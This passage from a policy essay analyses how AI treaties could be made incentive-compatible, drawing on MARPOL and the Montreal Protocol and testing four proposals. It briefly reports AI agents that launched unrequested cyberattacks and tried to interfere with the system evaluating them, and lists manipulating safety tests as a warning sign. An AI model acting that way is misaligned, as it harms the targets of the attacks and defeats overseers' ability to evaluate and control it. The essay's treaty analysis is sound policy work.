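Mitchell acknowledges that the equipment may have cost more than the cleaner sea was worth. A treaty designer may still have to choose an inefficient rule if too many people would break the efficient one.

### AI rules that work like equipment

Limits on how developers use their chips resemble the discharge limits. A developer can break a cap on training runs, a ban on certain research or a rule about military use at any time, and the evidence stays inside its own buildings. Developers decide whether to obey a compute threshold with every training run, even though a numerical limit looks as definite as a ballast tank.

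Rules about the chips and data centres themselves are closer to the equipment rule. Governments could register every advanced chip at the factory, ban the sale of chips without certain safety features, or require large data centres to get a licence before they receive power. Nvidia and TSMC could take the role of the shipyards, and banks and insurers could refuse to deal with uncertified data centres.

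The comparison with tankers has limits. A tanker has to visit foreign ports, where it can be detained, but a data centre stays in one country. Foreign governments can only withhold new chips and spare parts or keep the data centre's services out of their markets. Shipowners were also private companies whose cheating did little for their governments, whereas a government that wants a secret AI programme can order its own inspectors and insurers to ignore it. And separate ballast tanks physically keep oil out of ballast water, but a registered chip can still be used to train a forbidden model unless something in the chip prevents it.

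### How the Montreal Protocol won over India

MARPOL's equipment rule targeted shipowners, but the Montreal Protocol also had to give reluctant governments a reason to join. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners that were damaging the ozone layer. Under the treaty's original trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders within a year after the treaty took effect. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export CFCs to outsiders. Each new member therefore left outsiders with fewer countries to trade CFCs with.

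Members also paid poorer countries to join. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 set up a fund to help them replace CFCs, and the treaty gave countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, attributes the treaty's success to this fund and to the rules on sharing replacement technology.

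India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it planned to produce and use more CFCs. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it changed its mind as its potential market shrank and members offered to help pay for replacements. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records that India joined both the treaty and its London amendment on 19 June 1992. That was six months before the new export ban took effect, so the date is consistent with both explanations but doesn't show which mattered more.

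Payments raise the value of joining a treaty, while trade limits lower the value of staying out. In the earlier invented example, honest membership was worth 4.8 and staying outside was worth 5, so a state stayed out. A payment of 1 would raise the value of membership to 5.8, while a trade loss of 1 would lower the value of staying outside to 4. Either would make the state willing to join, as long as inspection reduced its payoff by no more than 0.8. But donors have to make the payment, whereas a trade limit costs little once everyone has joined, because there are no outsiders left to exclude.

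The treaty also changed what companies wanted. CFCs had come off patent, and DuPont, the leading American producer, could hope to earn more from replacements. Some experts credit the treaty's success to the industry's support. But according to Inside Climate News, Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, remembers that companies opposed the treaty until governments signed it and only then began to look seriously for alternatives. Frontier AI developers have less to gain from a similar treaty because they have no obvious substitute to sell. Barrett has a similar reservation about climate treaties, since fossil fuels power the whole economy, while CFCs went into only a few products.

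Even the Montreal Protocol has not stopped all cheating. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) cites evidence that China increased its production and use of CFC-11, a banned chemical. When a country misses its targets, the other members usually offer help and suspend its treaty rights only in extreme cases. Many governments have added pressure by including clauses on ozone-damaging chemicals in 44 regional trade agreements. Lundberg and colleagues found that countries in such agreements ratified later amendments to the protocol faster. The clauses also prevented the rise in use of these chemicals that otherwise followed a new trade agreement. They did so whether or not anyone could enforce them through the agreement's own procedures, so the threat of trade penalties cannot be the whole explanation.

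### Would governments have acted anyway?

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) agree with Victor that countries often comply well because treaties require little of them. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, reached a similar conclusion about cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. Richer countries had cut more, which is consistent with each government pursuing its own interest without cooperating.

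Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emission figures behind this result were estimates, which overstated the cuts. The link with income seemed to come from the estimation method, and Wagner rejected the pattern after switching to figures that countries had reported to UNEP. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments could only have acted on the estimates available at the time, and that stockpiling might have distorted the reported figures. Even if they are right about the early cuts, their study offers little evidence about India, which joined later.

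*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) estimated what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In data on about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, CFC production grew with national income until income reached about $16,000 a person. Many developing countries were still far below that level, so the paper projected that world production would have tripled over the next fifty years. This assumes that the old pattern would have continued, but governments were learning more about the danger and might have acted on it.

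Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol and rejected free-riding as an explanation. This could be because trade limits removed the advantage of staying out, or because few governments saw an advantage in the first place.

Self-interest probably explains some of the early cuts in rich countries. India had planned to expand production, so self-interest explains its decision less well unless we also consider the treaty's terms. That decision counts against the strong reading of Stennett's claim, that governments' existing incentives determine which rules are possible. So does the fact that tanker owners bought ballast tanks they did not want. But enough governments had to want each treaty before its terms could influence anyone else.

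### Chips, models and access to markets

Several proposals for an AI treaty would reward states that join. An American offer of advanced chips would make membership more valuable to China and to countries that depend on imports. The US government would have to license the sales, and American developers might object to stronger competitors, though Nvidia would gain customers. The Chinese government would also have to want the chips, and it appears to be discouraging companies from buying those already on offer.

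How a reward is delivered affects the temptation to cheat. The table starts from the payoffs in the earlier two-state deal and assumes no false findings and no other penalty. Each reward is worth 2. Chips delivered in advance add another 3 to the payoff from successful cheating, because a secret programme can use them. Instalments stop when inspectors catch a cheat, and this simple example assumes that the cheat then loses the whole reward.

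| Reward | Comply | Cheat and escape | Cheat and get caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 2 | 50% |
| Money in advance | 8 | 12 | 4 | 50% |
| Money in instalments | 8 | 12 | 2 | 40% |
| Chips in advance | 8 | 15 | 4 | 64% |

All three rewards make joining more attractive, but only the instalments make cheating easier to deter. Renting out computing power in a foreign data centre and offering access to a model over the internet both work like instalments, because the provider can cut off a customer whose government breaks the treaty. Handing over a model's weights is more like delivering chips, because nobody can take them back. Access to American models would probably matter less to China, whose own models are only months behind, than to countries that build none.

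Countries that buy AI could also set conditions. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal discussed below, suggests that middle powers could open their markets only to AI agents that meet agreed standards. Developers who refused to meet them would lose customers, and the importing countries could act without the consent of Washington or Beijing. Like detaining ships in port, this works because the seller needs to enter a place the enforcing country controls. It would do little to stop secret military systems, which need no foreign customers.

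### A share of the benefits

Under a benefit-sharing deal, countries that lead in AI would promise part of their future gains to allies, poorer countries or even rivals. A country that restrained itself would have less to fear from falling behind. The leading governments would have to agree, and would probably need their legislatures to approve the spending and their companies to bear some of the cost.

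But such a deal may reward the wrong party. In the earlier example of a race without disaster, a leader with an 80% chance of winning preferred racing to mutual restraint, which was worth 3. Its rival, with a 20% chance, would value the race at only 1.6 and so would prefer the treaty even without shared benefits. Having to share its gains would give the leader even less reason to sign. Benefit sharing could still help if the rival objected to inspection or wanted to cheat, but the treaty would have to offer the leader something too.

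The recipient also has to believe the promise. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing benefit-sharing promises over time among the main obstacles to AI treaties. A country that gained an overwhelming lead could stop paying, and by then its partners might have nothing left to withhold. Payments from current revenue, or money deposited in advance with a third party, would be more believable than a share of profits that may arrive in ten years.

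### A minimum number of members

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. Early signatories therefore don't have to restrain themselves alone, and the clause can reduce free-riding.

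In the earlier example of ten states, each state that exercises restraint loses 3 and makes all ten safer by 1 apiece. A state gets 7 if all ten stay in the treaty and 9 if it alone drops out. If the treaty takes effect only when all ten join, a state that refuses gets 0, so it does better to join. With a threshold of four, the four members would gain only 1 each, while the six outsiders would gain 4 each.

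A high threshold therefore protects more people, but it also lets any one state demand concessions from the others in return for joining. The clause may also stop working once the treaty takes effect. If one of the ten members leaves, the other nine still gain 6 each by continuing, so they have little reason to carry out a threat to end the treaty. Drafters could make the treaty end automatically when membership falls too low, although the remaining members could agree to revive it.

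The number of countries that have joined would be a poor test of when a frontier AI treaty should take effect, and their share of computing power would not be much better. If every country except China joined, the treaty could cover about 90% of the AI compute added since 2022. The simpler solution is a clause that names the United States and China and requires both to join before the treaty takes effect. Each would then know that it would not be bound while the other stayed out and raced ahead, and no party would have to pay for that assurance. The clause would not stop either from cheating afterwards.

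### Limits built into hardware

Chip makers could design AI chips that run very large jobs only with recent digital permission from the treaty's members. Researchers call such features hardware-enabled guarantees. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) describes a version in which the members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any member can halt development by withholding its key.

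This would give a government less to gain from cheating, because its treaty-approved chips would be useless for a secret project. It would also risk more, since the other members could immediately stop its declared projects if they caught it. The feature would both prevent violations and let members punish them, much as separate ballast tanks did.

Chip designers and manufacturers would have to build the feature, and the United States, China and every other member would have to accept it in their own data centres. Few governments would want a foreign power to be able to switch off computers that their economies and armed forces depend on. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected security flaws in chips made for the Chinese market, so Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American key unless Washington let it hold an equivalent key to American data centres.

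If any one keyholder can stop the chips, adding keyholders also raises the risk of a wrongful shutdown. If each has a 5% chance of withholding its key without good reason in any year, the risk is about 10% a year with two keyholders and 40% with ten. Requiring several keyholders to agree would reduce that risk, but it would also let a violator's allies block a justified shutdown.

The millions of AI chips already in use would remain a loophole until owners replaced or modified them. MARPOL had the same problem with older tankers and gave their owners until 1985 to install equipment. An AI treaty might have less time. Finke assumes in the recommendations that the hardware does not exist, in which case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, a much weaker incentive.

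### AI agents that obey treaties

Treaty limits could also be built into the software. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow a government's instructions except where doing so would break a designated treaty. Governments would first agree on the text the agents must obey. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and Scale AI markets a military model, Defense Llama, whose training data included the laws of war.

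AI agents that refuse to help break a treaty would also reduce a government's payoff from cheating. If such agents ran much of its research, logistics and cyber operations, a leader who wanted to break the treaty would have to find people or other software to do the work. That would get harder as governments came to rely on agents. But another country would gain confidence only if it could check which agents the government was using, because a state could show inspectors a model that follows the treaty and run an unrestricted one elsewhere.

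This is like the equipment rule in that inspectors would examine a piece of software once instead of watching thousands of separate decisions. But a government can replace software far more easily than a shipowner can remove a ballast tank. The idea would work better on hardware that ran only approved models, and that hardware would need all the consents described above.

Governments would have to accept that their own AI agents might refuse orders, perhaps during a war. They would also have to agree on how agents should interpret the treaty, since negotiators often settle disputes with deliberately vague wording. *Treaty-Following AI* considers the ordinary legal rules for interpreting treaties and also special rules, with a tribunal to settle disagreements. It argues that a state should be legally responsible for the actions of any agent it deploys.

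The proposal covers only agents deployed by states, so a separate rule would have to cover research at private companies. Agents would also have to obey reliably. Developers seem unable to guarantee this yet, since OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that no one had requested, which prompted Amodei to call for a slower pace.

### How members can leave

A government may be more willing to sign a treaty it can leave, but an easy exit gives others less reason to rely on its promise. Finke compared the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. The exit terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

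| Treaty | Exit terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years' notice and a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan gave notice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months' notice after extraordinary events | No member has left |
| Montreal Protocol | One year's notice, after the first four years | No member has left |
| New START, on nuclear weapons | Three months' notice after extraordinary events; ten-year term with one extension | Russia suspended participation before it expired |
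| Paris climate agreement | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

Whether a state stays in a treaty seems to depend more on what it gains by staying than on how much notice it must give before leaving. Japan left the naval treaty even though it required long notice, while most members have stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires only short notice.

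For a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, Finke recommends letting members withdraw only after extraordinary events and with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that gave notice at once could resume development by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined.

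This reasoning fits a threat from outside the treaty better than a planned breakout by a member. A member already has data centres and could start a large training run on the day its notice expired. The notice period would give the other members warning. Four months would be enough for a leader that needed two months to restart, as in one of Gan's examples, but the departing country could use that time to gather data and build more capacity. A longer period would give more warning but leave members slower to respond to an outsider. Drafters could allow a quick exit only when inspectors confirm that an outsider is approaching the limit, and require longer notice otherwise.

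Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. International law generally does not let a state leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it, they all consent, or circumstances change fundamentally. A powerful state could still leave illegally, though this would damage its reputation more than a legal withdrawal would.

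### When the limits should loosen

Companies and governments that expect large gains from AI have more reason to resist a permanent cap than one that can loosen as the danger falls. Finke compares several possible triggers for loosening a cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer, and developers could spend the final months preparing for rapid development afterward. A period without serious AI incidents would be weak evidence of safety because more powerful systems might behave differently. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident. Progress in safety research would track the danger more closely, but experts disagree on how much progress would be enough, and developers would have a large financial interest in their verdict.

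Finke recommends setting the cap first and deciding later how to relax it. A new organisation would spend five years working out conditions that covered loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. The main ozone treaties also postponed important decisions, but the first of them imposed no binding cuts while governments studied the problem.

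Under Finke's plan, the member most eager to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension, and let the treaty expire. If the cap continued by default, the most cautious member would have more bargaining power instead, which might discourage others from joining. Finke suggests that consent from a chosen group of members might be enough, though the United States and China would each want to be in that group.

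Five years may also be too long to leave the first terms unchanged. In Gan's main example, the monitoring that both countries would pay for could deter cheating for only about 19 months. Members of a treaty with similar costs would need to review its inspections and chip limits within that time, long before they decided whether to relax the cap.

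## Current AI treaty proposals tested against incentives

A government deciding whether to sign an AI treaty has to weigh its inspections, rewards, penalties and exit terms together. Six questions cover them:

1. Who must act, and are they able to?
2. What would each of them gain over having no deal?
3. What would successful cheating pay?
4. Would others see the cheating in time to respond?
5. Who would punish a cheat, and why would they bother?
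6. Would these answers still hold in several years?

What a party gains determines whether it meets the joining condition from the two-state deal. The payoff from cheating, the chance of detection and the penalty determine whether it meets the complying condition. A proposal can work even if it is weak on some of these points. For example, if a country would gain little by cheating, inspectors can deter violations even if they would miss most of them. But a party that must act and would lose by acting will block the treaty unless somebody compensates it.

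### What the four proposals would do

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any above 10²². The ban is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models. Members would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. They would also ban research that could make AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a council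 initially made up of the United States and China would run the treaty by unanimous consent.

Plan A would slow AI development without halting it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, explained the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Both countries would prevent AI systems from rapidly improving AI, make developers publish how they train frontier models, and let other companies and countries catch up. American companies would build new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose these data centres and return to roughly where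 they had started. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of developers' models, security and management above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause a project only if the audit revealed unacceptable risks. The proposal is based on a review of others, whose thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

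In Fortune in September 2026, Wagman outlined a pact in which the United States and China would agree in advance on signs that AI was approaching a dangerous capability. These might include systems doing much more AI research by themselves, cleverer attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. If AI was approaching the capability faster than safeguards were improving, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before AI reached it, but the pact would set no permanent speed limit.

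### Who must act

MIRI's halt treaty would affect many more people than just the frontier developers. A cluster of 16 H100s is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, so governments would have to make universities and small companies move their chips. They would also have to watch the people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them.

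Plan A would need fewer people to change their behaviour, but each would have to change more. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an American president cannot order it alone, because private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. He argues that Plan A assumes the United States can suddenly command its industry as China does, and that China will become as open to auditors as the United States. Canada and Mongolia would also have to host foreign data centres that a neighbour might destroy. Frontier developers would have to publish their trade secrets, and the AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to oppose the plan strongly.

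The conditional treaty would rely on safety institutes that can judge a frontier model and order a pause, but neither the United States nor China has one ready to do this. Scholefield and colleagues list safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that many Chinese ministries have a stake in AI, but Beijing still lacks a frontier evaluator with clear authority. An American executive order of June 2026 started a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete.

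Wagman's pact would need the fewest parties, only the two governments and a handful of companies. The governments would still need legal power to make a company stop work when a warning sign appeared.

### What each side would gain

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's technological lead, cost companies money and risk exposing secrets. They argue that avoiding even a 10% chance of human extinction is worth all this. This argument can persuade only a government that believes the figure, and they judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. Trump's repeated dismissal of such fears suggests that this is still true of the United States.

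Plan A would give China access to American training methods, which Kokotajlo called "a serious concession to China". In return, the United States would lock in part of its advantage in computing power. Friedman argues that the concessions most likely to attract China are also the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman therefore criticizes the plan for treating a shared interest as an incentive-compatible bargain, because both governments may fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should give up what.

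Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan was "kind of incentive-compatible for everyone, or almost everyone", because nearly everyone should fear somebody else controlling superintelligence. That fear is a reason to prefer the deal to a race, but incentive compatibility requires that each party also do better by obeying the deal than by cheating, which the argument does not show. The plan also needs the consent of the exceptions, the presidents or chief executives who expect to control superintelligence and so have the most reason to refuse. Kokotajlo replies that even they should worry that a frightened rival might start a war.

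Friedman's objection does not rule out every bargain. In the earlier race without disaster, the likely winner valued racing at 3.4 and its rival at 1.6, while each valued mutual restraint at 3. Together, the two countries value restraint at 6 and the race at 5, so both would prefer the treaty if the rival gave the likely winner a concession worth between 0.4 and 1.4. Under Plan A, the likely winner instead makes a large concession to its rival.

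Fear of disaster could make that acceptable. Suppose a race also risks a disaster that each country values at −16. Once the leader puts the risk above about 2%, it prefers restraint even if the rival concedes nothing. If the leader must also give up 1 unit, the threshold rises to about 7%. With these invented numbers, Plan A's terms would suit a government that shared the drafters' fears but not one that thought the danger remote.

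China may not want the deal either. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that waiting favors them. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that China leads the United States in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and may not believe that an American lead of about eight months in AI would be decisive. One of the plan's drafters agreed that this would weaken China's motive, but replied that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. Friedman suggests that Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves.

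The only official US-China talks on AI before 2026, held in Geneva in 2024, give some evidence of what China would ask for. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. If Beijing still wants chips in return for cooperating on safety, it would be reluctant to accept Plan A's guaranteed American lead in computing power.

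The conditional treaty and Wagman's pact would be easier to join, because neither would stop any work until something went wrong. But the leading country would probably trigger a pause first. If only the country that reached a warning sign had to stop, China could catch up without breaking any rule during an American pause of about seven months, the average American lead. If both had to stop at the same time, the pause would keep China behind. Negotiators would have to settle which countries must pause before either proposal could work, and American hawks would be suspicious. The National Institute for Public Policy already argues that China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

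### What cheating would pay

Under the halt treaty, every other country's models would stay where they were, so a country that secretly made a small advance could take the lead. Governments that accepted MIRI's warnings would not want to build superintelligence, but they might still want a better military model. The limit is so low that they could break the rules many times over without getting close to superintelligence.

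Under Plan A, a secret project would have to catch up with legal projects that were still improving and had far more chips. But published research would help it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's drafters, estimates that a secret project could use 38% of all progress if developers published their training methods, compared with 7% if auditors kept the methods secret. Openness would also reduce what companies could earn from a breakthrough, including one in safety research, because competitors would copy it. The plan would therefore subsidise safety research.

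The reward for cheating under Plan A would grow in the mid-2030s, when both countries would stop advancing AI once it matched the best human experts and spend years making it safe. The legal projects would no longer be pulling ahead, so a secret project could gain on them, as it would under the halt treaty.

Before a pause, a developer that cheated on the conditional treaty would avoid an audit and perhaps some delay. Once the institutes ordered a pause, a secret project could gain a lead, so the temptation to cheat would be strongest when the danger was greatest. Wagman's pact has the same problem and also allows an easier kind of cheating, because a company that does not measure how much of its research is done by AI has no warning sign to report.

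### Whether others would notice in time

The small clusters that the halt treaty leaves unmonitored would pose little danger at first. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But a hidden site with 10,000 of them would take three days, so the treaty depends on finding existing chips. Scher and colleagues would find them through company records, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They reject voluntary declarations because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips.

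Plan A has the same problem, but its drafters are optimistic about solving it. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects governments to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for outside researchers was slightly lower, but governments could also demand sales records from Nvidia and TSMC. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1% to the price of a new data centre.

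The verification equipment is not ready. Alexander says it would take one or two years, while Friedman reports that the project's own assessment found core verification work either not started or behind schedule. One of the drafters estimated that a well-run Chinese secret project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a risk of around 20% that some secret project would overtake the deal, or be on course to. Smuggling also makes verification harder because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are, so it could be unable to prove its compliance even if it were honest.

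The conditional treaty's auditors would learn a lot about declared models, but the tests they would rely on are still crude. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute, which says tests cannot certify that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who notes that a model able to answer difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Many results would therefore be unclear, and the treaty would need a rule for them. Developers would benefit from the doubt if auditors had to prove that a model was dangerous. Some proposals recommend that developers prove it is safe instead, but a rival government could then use the doubt to delay them.

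Foreign governments might see one of Wagman's warning signs, a jump in computing power, from outside, but most of the others only from inside a laboratory. Wagman recognises that independent evaluators working in American companies would not reassure Beijing, and says perfect verification is impossible.

The two governments would also have to set numerical thresholds for the warning signs. According to Wagman, AI agents in the OpenAI incident that prompted Amodei's September essay went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. That looks like one of the warning signs, but if the pact had been in force, the United States and China could have argued for months over whether the incident was serious enough to require a pause.

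### Who would punish a cheat

The halt treaty allows the widest range of penalties, from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. But the council decides unanimously, and MIRI gives it the power to approve short-notice inspections, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Members could still act on their own evidence. A strike on a small country's data centre is conceivable, but a strike on an American or Chinese one could start a nuclear war, so neither government would find that threat very believable.

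A more believable response would be for the other country to resume its own development. But a government that agreed with MIRI that racing would probably kill everyone would not want to race, even after discovering its rival had cheated. Gan's model had the same problem when a race was very dangerous.

Plan A would make punishment easier by putting each country's new data centres near its rival. Each government would destroy its own data centres before leaving the deal, so that the other could not take them. Both would keep an agreed reserve of older chips, in proportions that preserved the pre-deal balance of power.

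*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements short of destruction. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but no equally clear sign shows that an AI project has become dangerous, and experts would probably disagree. A government might also trigger the destruction for another reason, such as believing that its own economy depended less on AI chips. Friedman adds that a false alarm could tempt one side to strike first. In reply, the drafter invited suggestions for a better procedure and said that even a loosely organised deal would improve on the present situation. That may be true, but a government would have to put much of its economy at risk before knowing how disputes would end.

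Under the conditional treaty, the institutes could order a pause, but a developer's own government would have to enforce it. The United States let the WTO's appeals body collapse after years of accepting its rulings, so American consent to a new international authority would give China little assurance.

Wagman wants cheating to be punished heavily enough that complying becomes the rational choice. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, whose risk group Wagman used to chair. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion to avoid trouble with their own regulators. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could do something similar to countries that broke an AI pact. As with insurers and oil tankers, the punishment would not depend on a government being willing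 to start a quarrel. But it would work best against countries that need foreign suppliers, and much less well against the United States or China.

### How long the answers would last

According to Friedman, AI 2040 itself gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, depending on the author, and gives an agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply only about a 2–8% chance that governments would make the deal and keep it in good condition for ten years. By late July, 80,000 Hours was reporting a range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Lawfare noted that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it. These numbers are the drafters' judgements, and nobody has a record of similar deals to check them against.

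The project defends Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". This answers the complaint that the plan is unlikely, since good advice may go unheeded. It does not answer Friedman, who accepts that the plan is a recommendation but objects that it assumes the political change it needs. Kokotajlo replies that the concessions are open to negotiation and that governments may come to want a deal they now reject. In about 100 war games the project ran, the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, though usually too late. People playing a war game do not face voters or lose money, so the games are weak evidence about real governments.

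Plan A at least has an end date, partly because its drafters expect any such deal to decay. Alexander points to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years before the United States left. The halt treaty might need to last for decades. If it broke down at the yearly rate the drafters expect for Plan A, it would have a 27% chance of surviving intact for 20 years and a 14% chance for 30. *A short summary of AI 2040* likewise says a permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades. Members of the project disagree about whether Plan A is better than a halt. *Five counterintuitive insights* ranks a complete halt below Plan A, while another contributor called a halt a serious proposal that "might even be better".

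Better algorithms would also weaken the halt treaty. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for three years, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could match a training run of 10²⁴ operations in just over two months instead of five years. The treaty therefore bans research as well as large training runs. But a new idea needs no building or power supply that inspectors could look for, so they would have to rely on interviews and informers. Gan assumed easier monitoring than this when setting a limit on how long it would stay affordable.

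The halt treaty's exit terms are also not very credible. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and then cooperate while the other members made sure it could not build superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave so it could build superintelligence would do better to prepare in secret without giving notice.

The conditional treaty and Wagman's pact could survive for years, because they would require little of members until a pause was due. But members would have to keep revising the conditions. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would update compute thresholds every year and others every couple of months. Each revision would give the leading developers another chance to lobby for a looser limit.

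### Whether the test rejects everything ambitious

All four proposals have at least one serious weakness, which may say more about the test than about them. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, raises the same worry on a larger scale. The paper sets out five conditions for what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

- Several independent parties are involved.
- Each can restrain itself or not, and those that do not harm the others.
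- Each does better by not restraining itself, whatever the others do.
- All would be better off if everyone showed restraint.
- Enforcing an agreement is difficult.

Dasdan's computer-checked proofs show that the third and fourth conditions are enough to produce a bad outcome when the parties choose only once. Advanced AI scores higher on Dasdan's severity index than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. Dasdan also finds structural barriers to all the standard solutions and to the deeper changes that might replace them.

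A framework that finds a barrier everywhere cannot help a government choose between treaties. A barrier also does not mean that cooperation will fail. Bank runs are on Dasdan's list, but deposit insurance has made them much rarer, and nuclear powers have agreed on real limits. The proof covers the prisoners' dilemma but not the stag hunt, and Dasdan claims only that AI development is a prisoners' dilemma if the payoffs fit. The index is a way of organising judgements rather than a measurement, because it depends on scores that Dasdan assigned.

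The six questions distinguish past treaties more clearly. Kyoto fails the questions about gains from joining and punishment, and the ban on biological weapons fails the one about detection. Two ambitious treaties pass. The 1987 missile treaty passes partly because each side could rebuild its missiles if the other cheated. It removed a whole class of weapons and lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of breaking it. The Montreal Protocol ended most production of some very useful chemicals.

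But these cases helped shape the questions, so they naturally fit them. The Iran agreement is a slightly fairer test. Inspectors could see what Iran was doing, Iran gained relief from sanctions, and other countries could restore the sanctions if it cheated. The deal would have passed every question except the final one, about whether the answers would hold over time. It failed that one when a new American president valued the deal less than the last one had. That verdict is much easier to reach in hindsight.

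The halt treaty and Plan A would be harder to join than Wagman's pact, but they include far more inspection, so the test does not simply favour the more modest proposals. Drafters could add what three of the proposals lack without changing their purpose. The conditional treaty needs a rule on whether both countries pause together, Wagman's pact needs agreed numbers and penalties, and Plan A needs steps between a complaint and the destruction of a data centre. But redrafting would not make the halt treaty attractive to a government that thinks superintelligence is safe to build.

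That last verdict depends on what governments believe now. If American and Chinese leaders came to fear a disaster as much as MIRI does, the halt treaty and Plan A would improve most in their fit with incentives, because both governments would see more benefit in joining and less in cheating.

In the table, E marks verdicts based mainly on evidence, such as official conduct, published measurements or existing institutions, and J marks those based mainly on judgement.

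| Question | Halt treaty | Plan A | Conditional treaty | Warning-signs pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can those who must act do so? | Doubtful: includes universities and individual researchers (J) | Doubtful: needs Congress, hostile companies, Canada and Mongolia (J) | Not yet: neither power has a suitable institute (E) | More likely: two governments and a few companies (J) |
| Would each side gain over no deal? | Not on Washington's present view of the danger (E) | Doubtful for both sides at present (J) | Perhaps, if they agree on who must pause (J) | Perhaps, if they agree on who must pause (J) |
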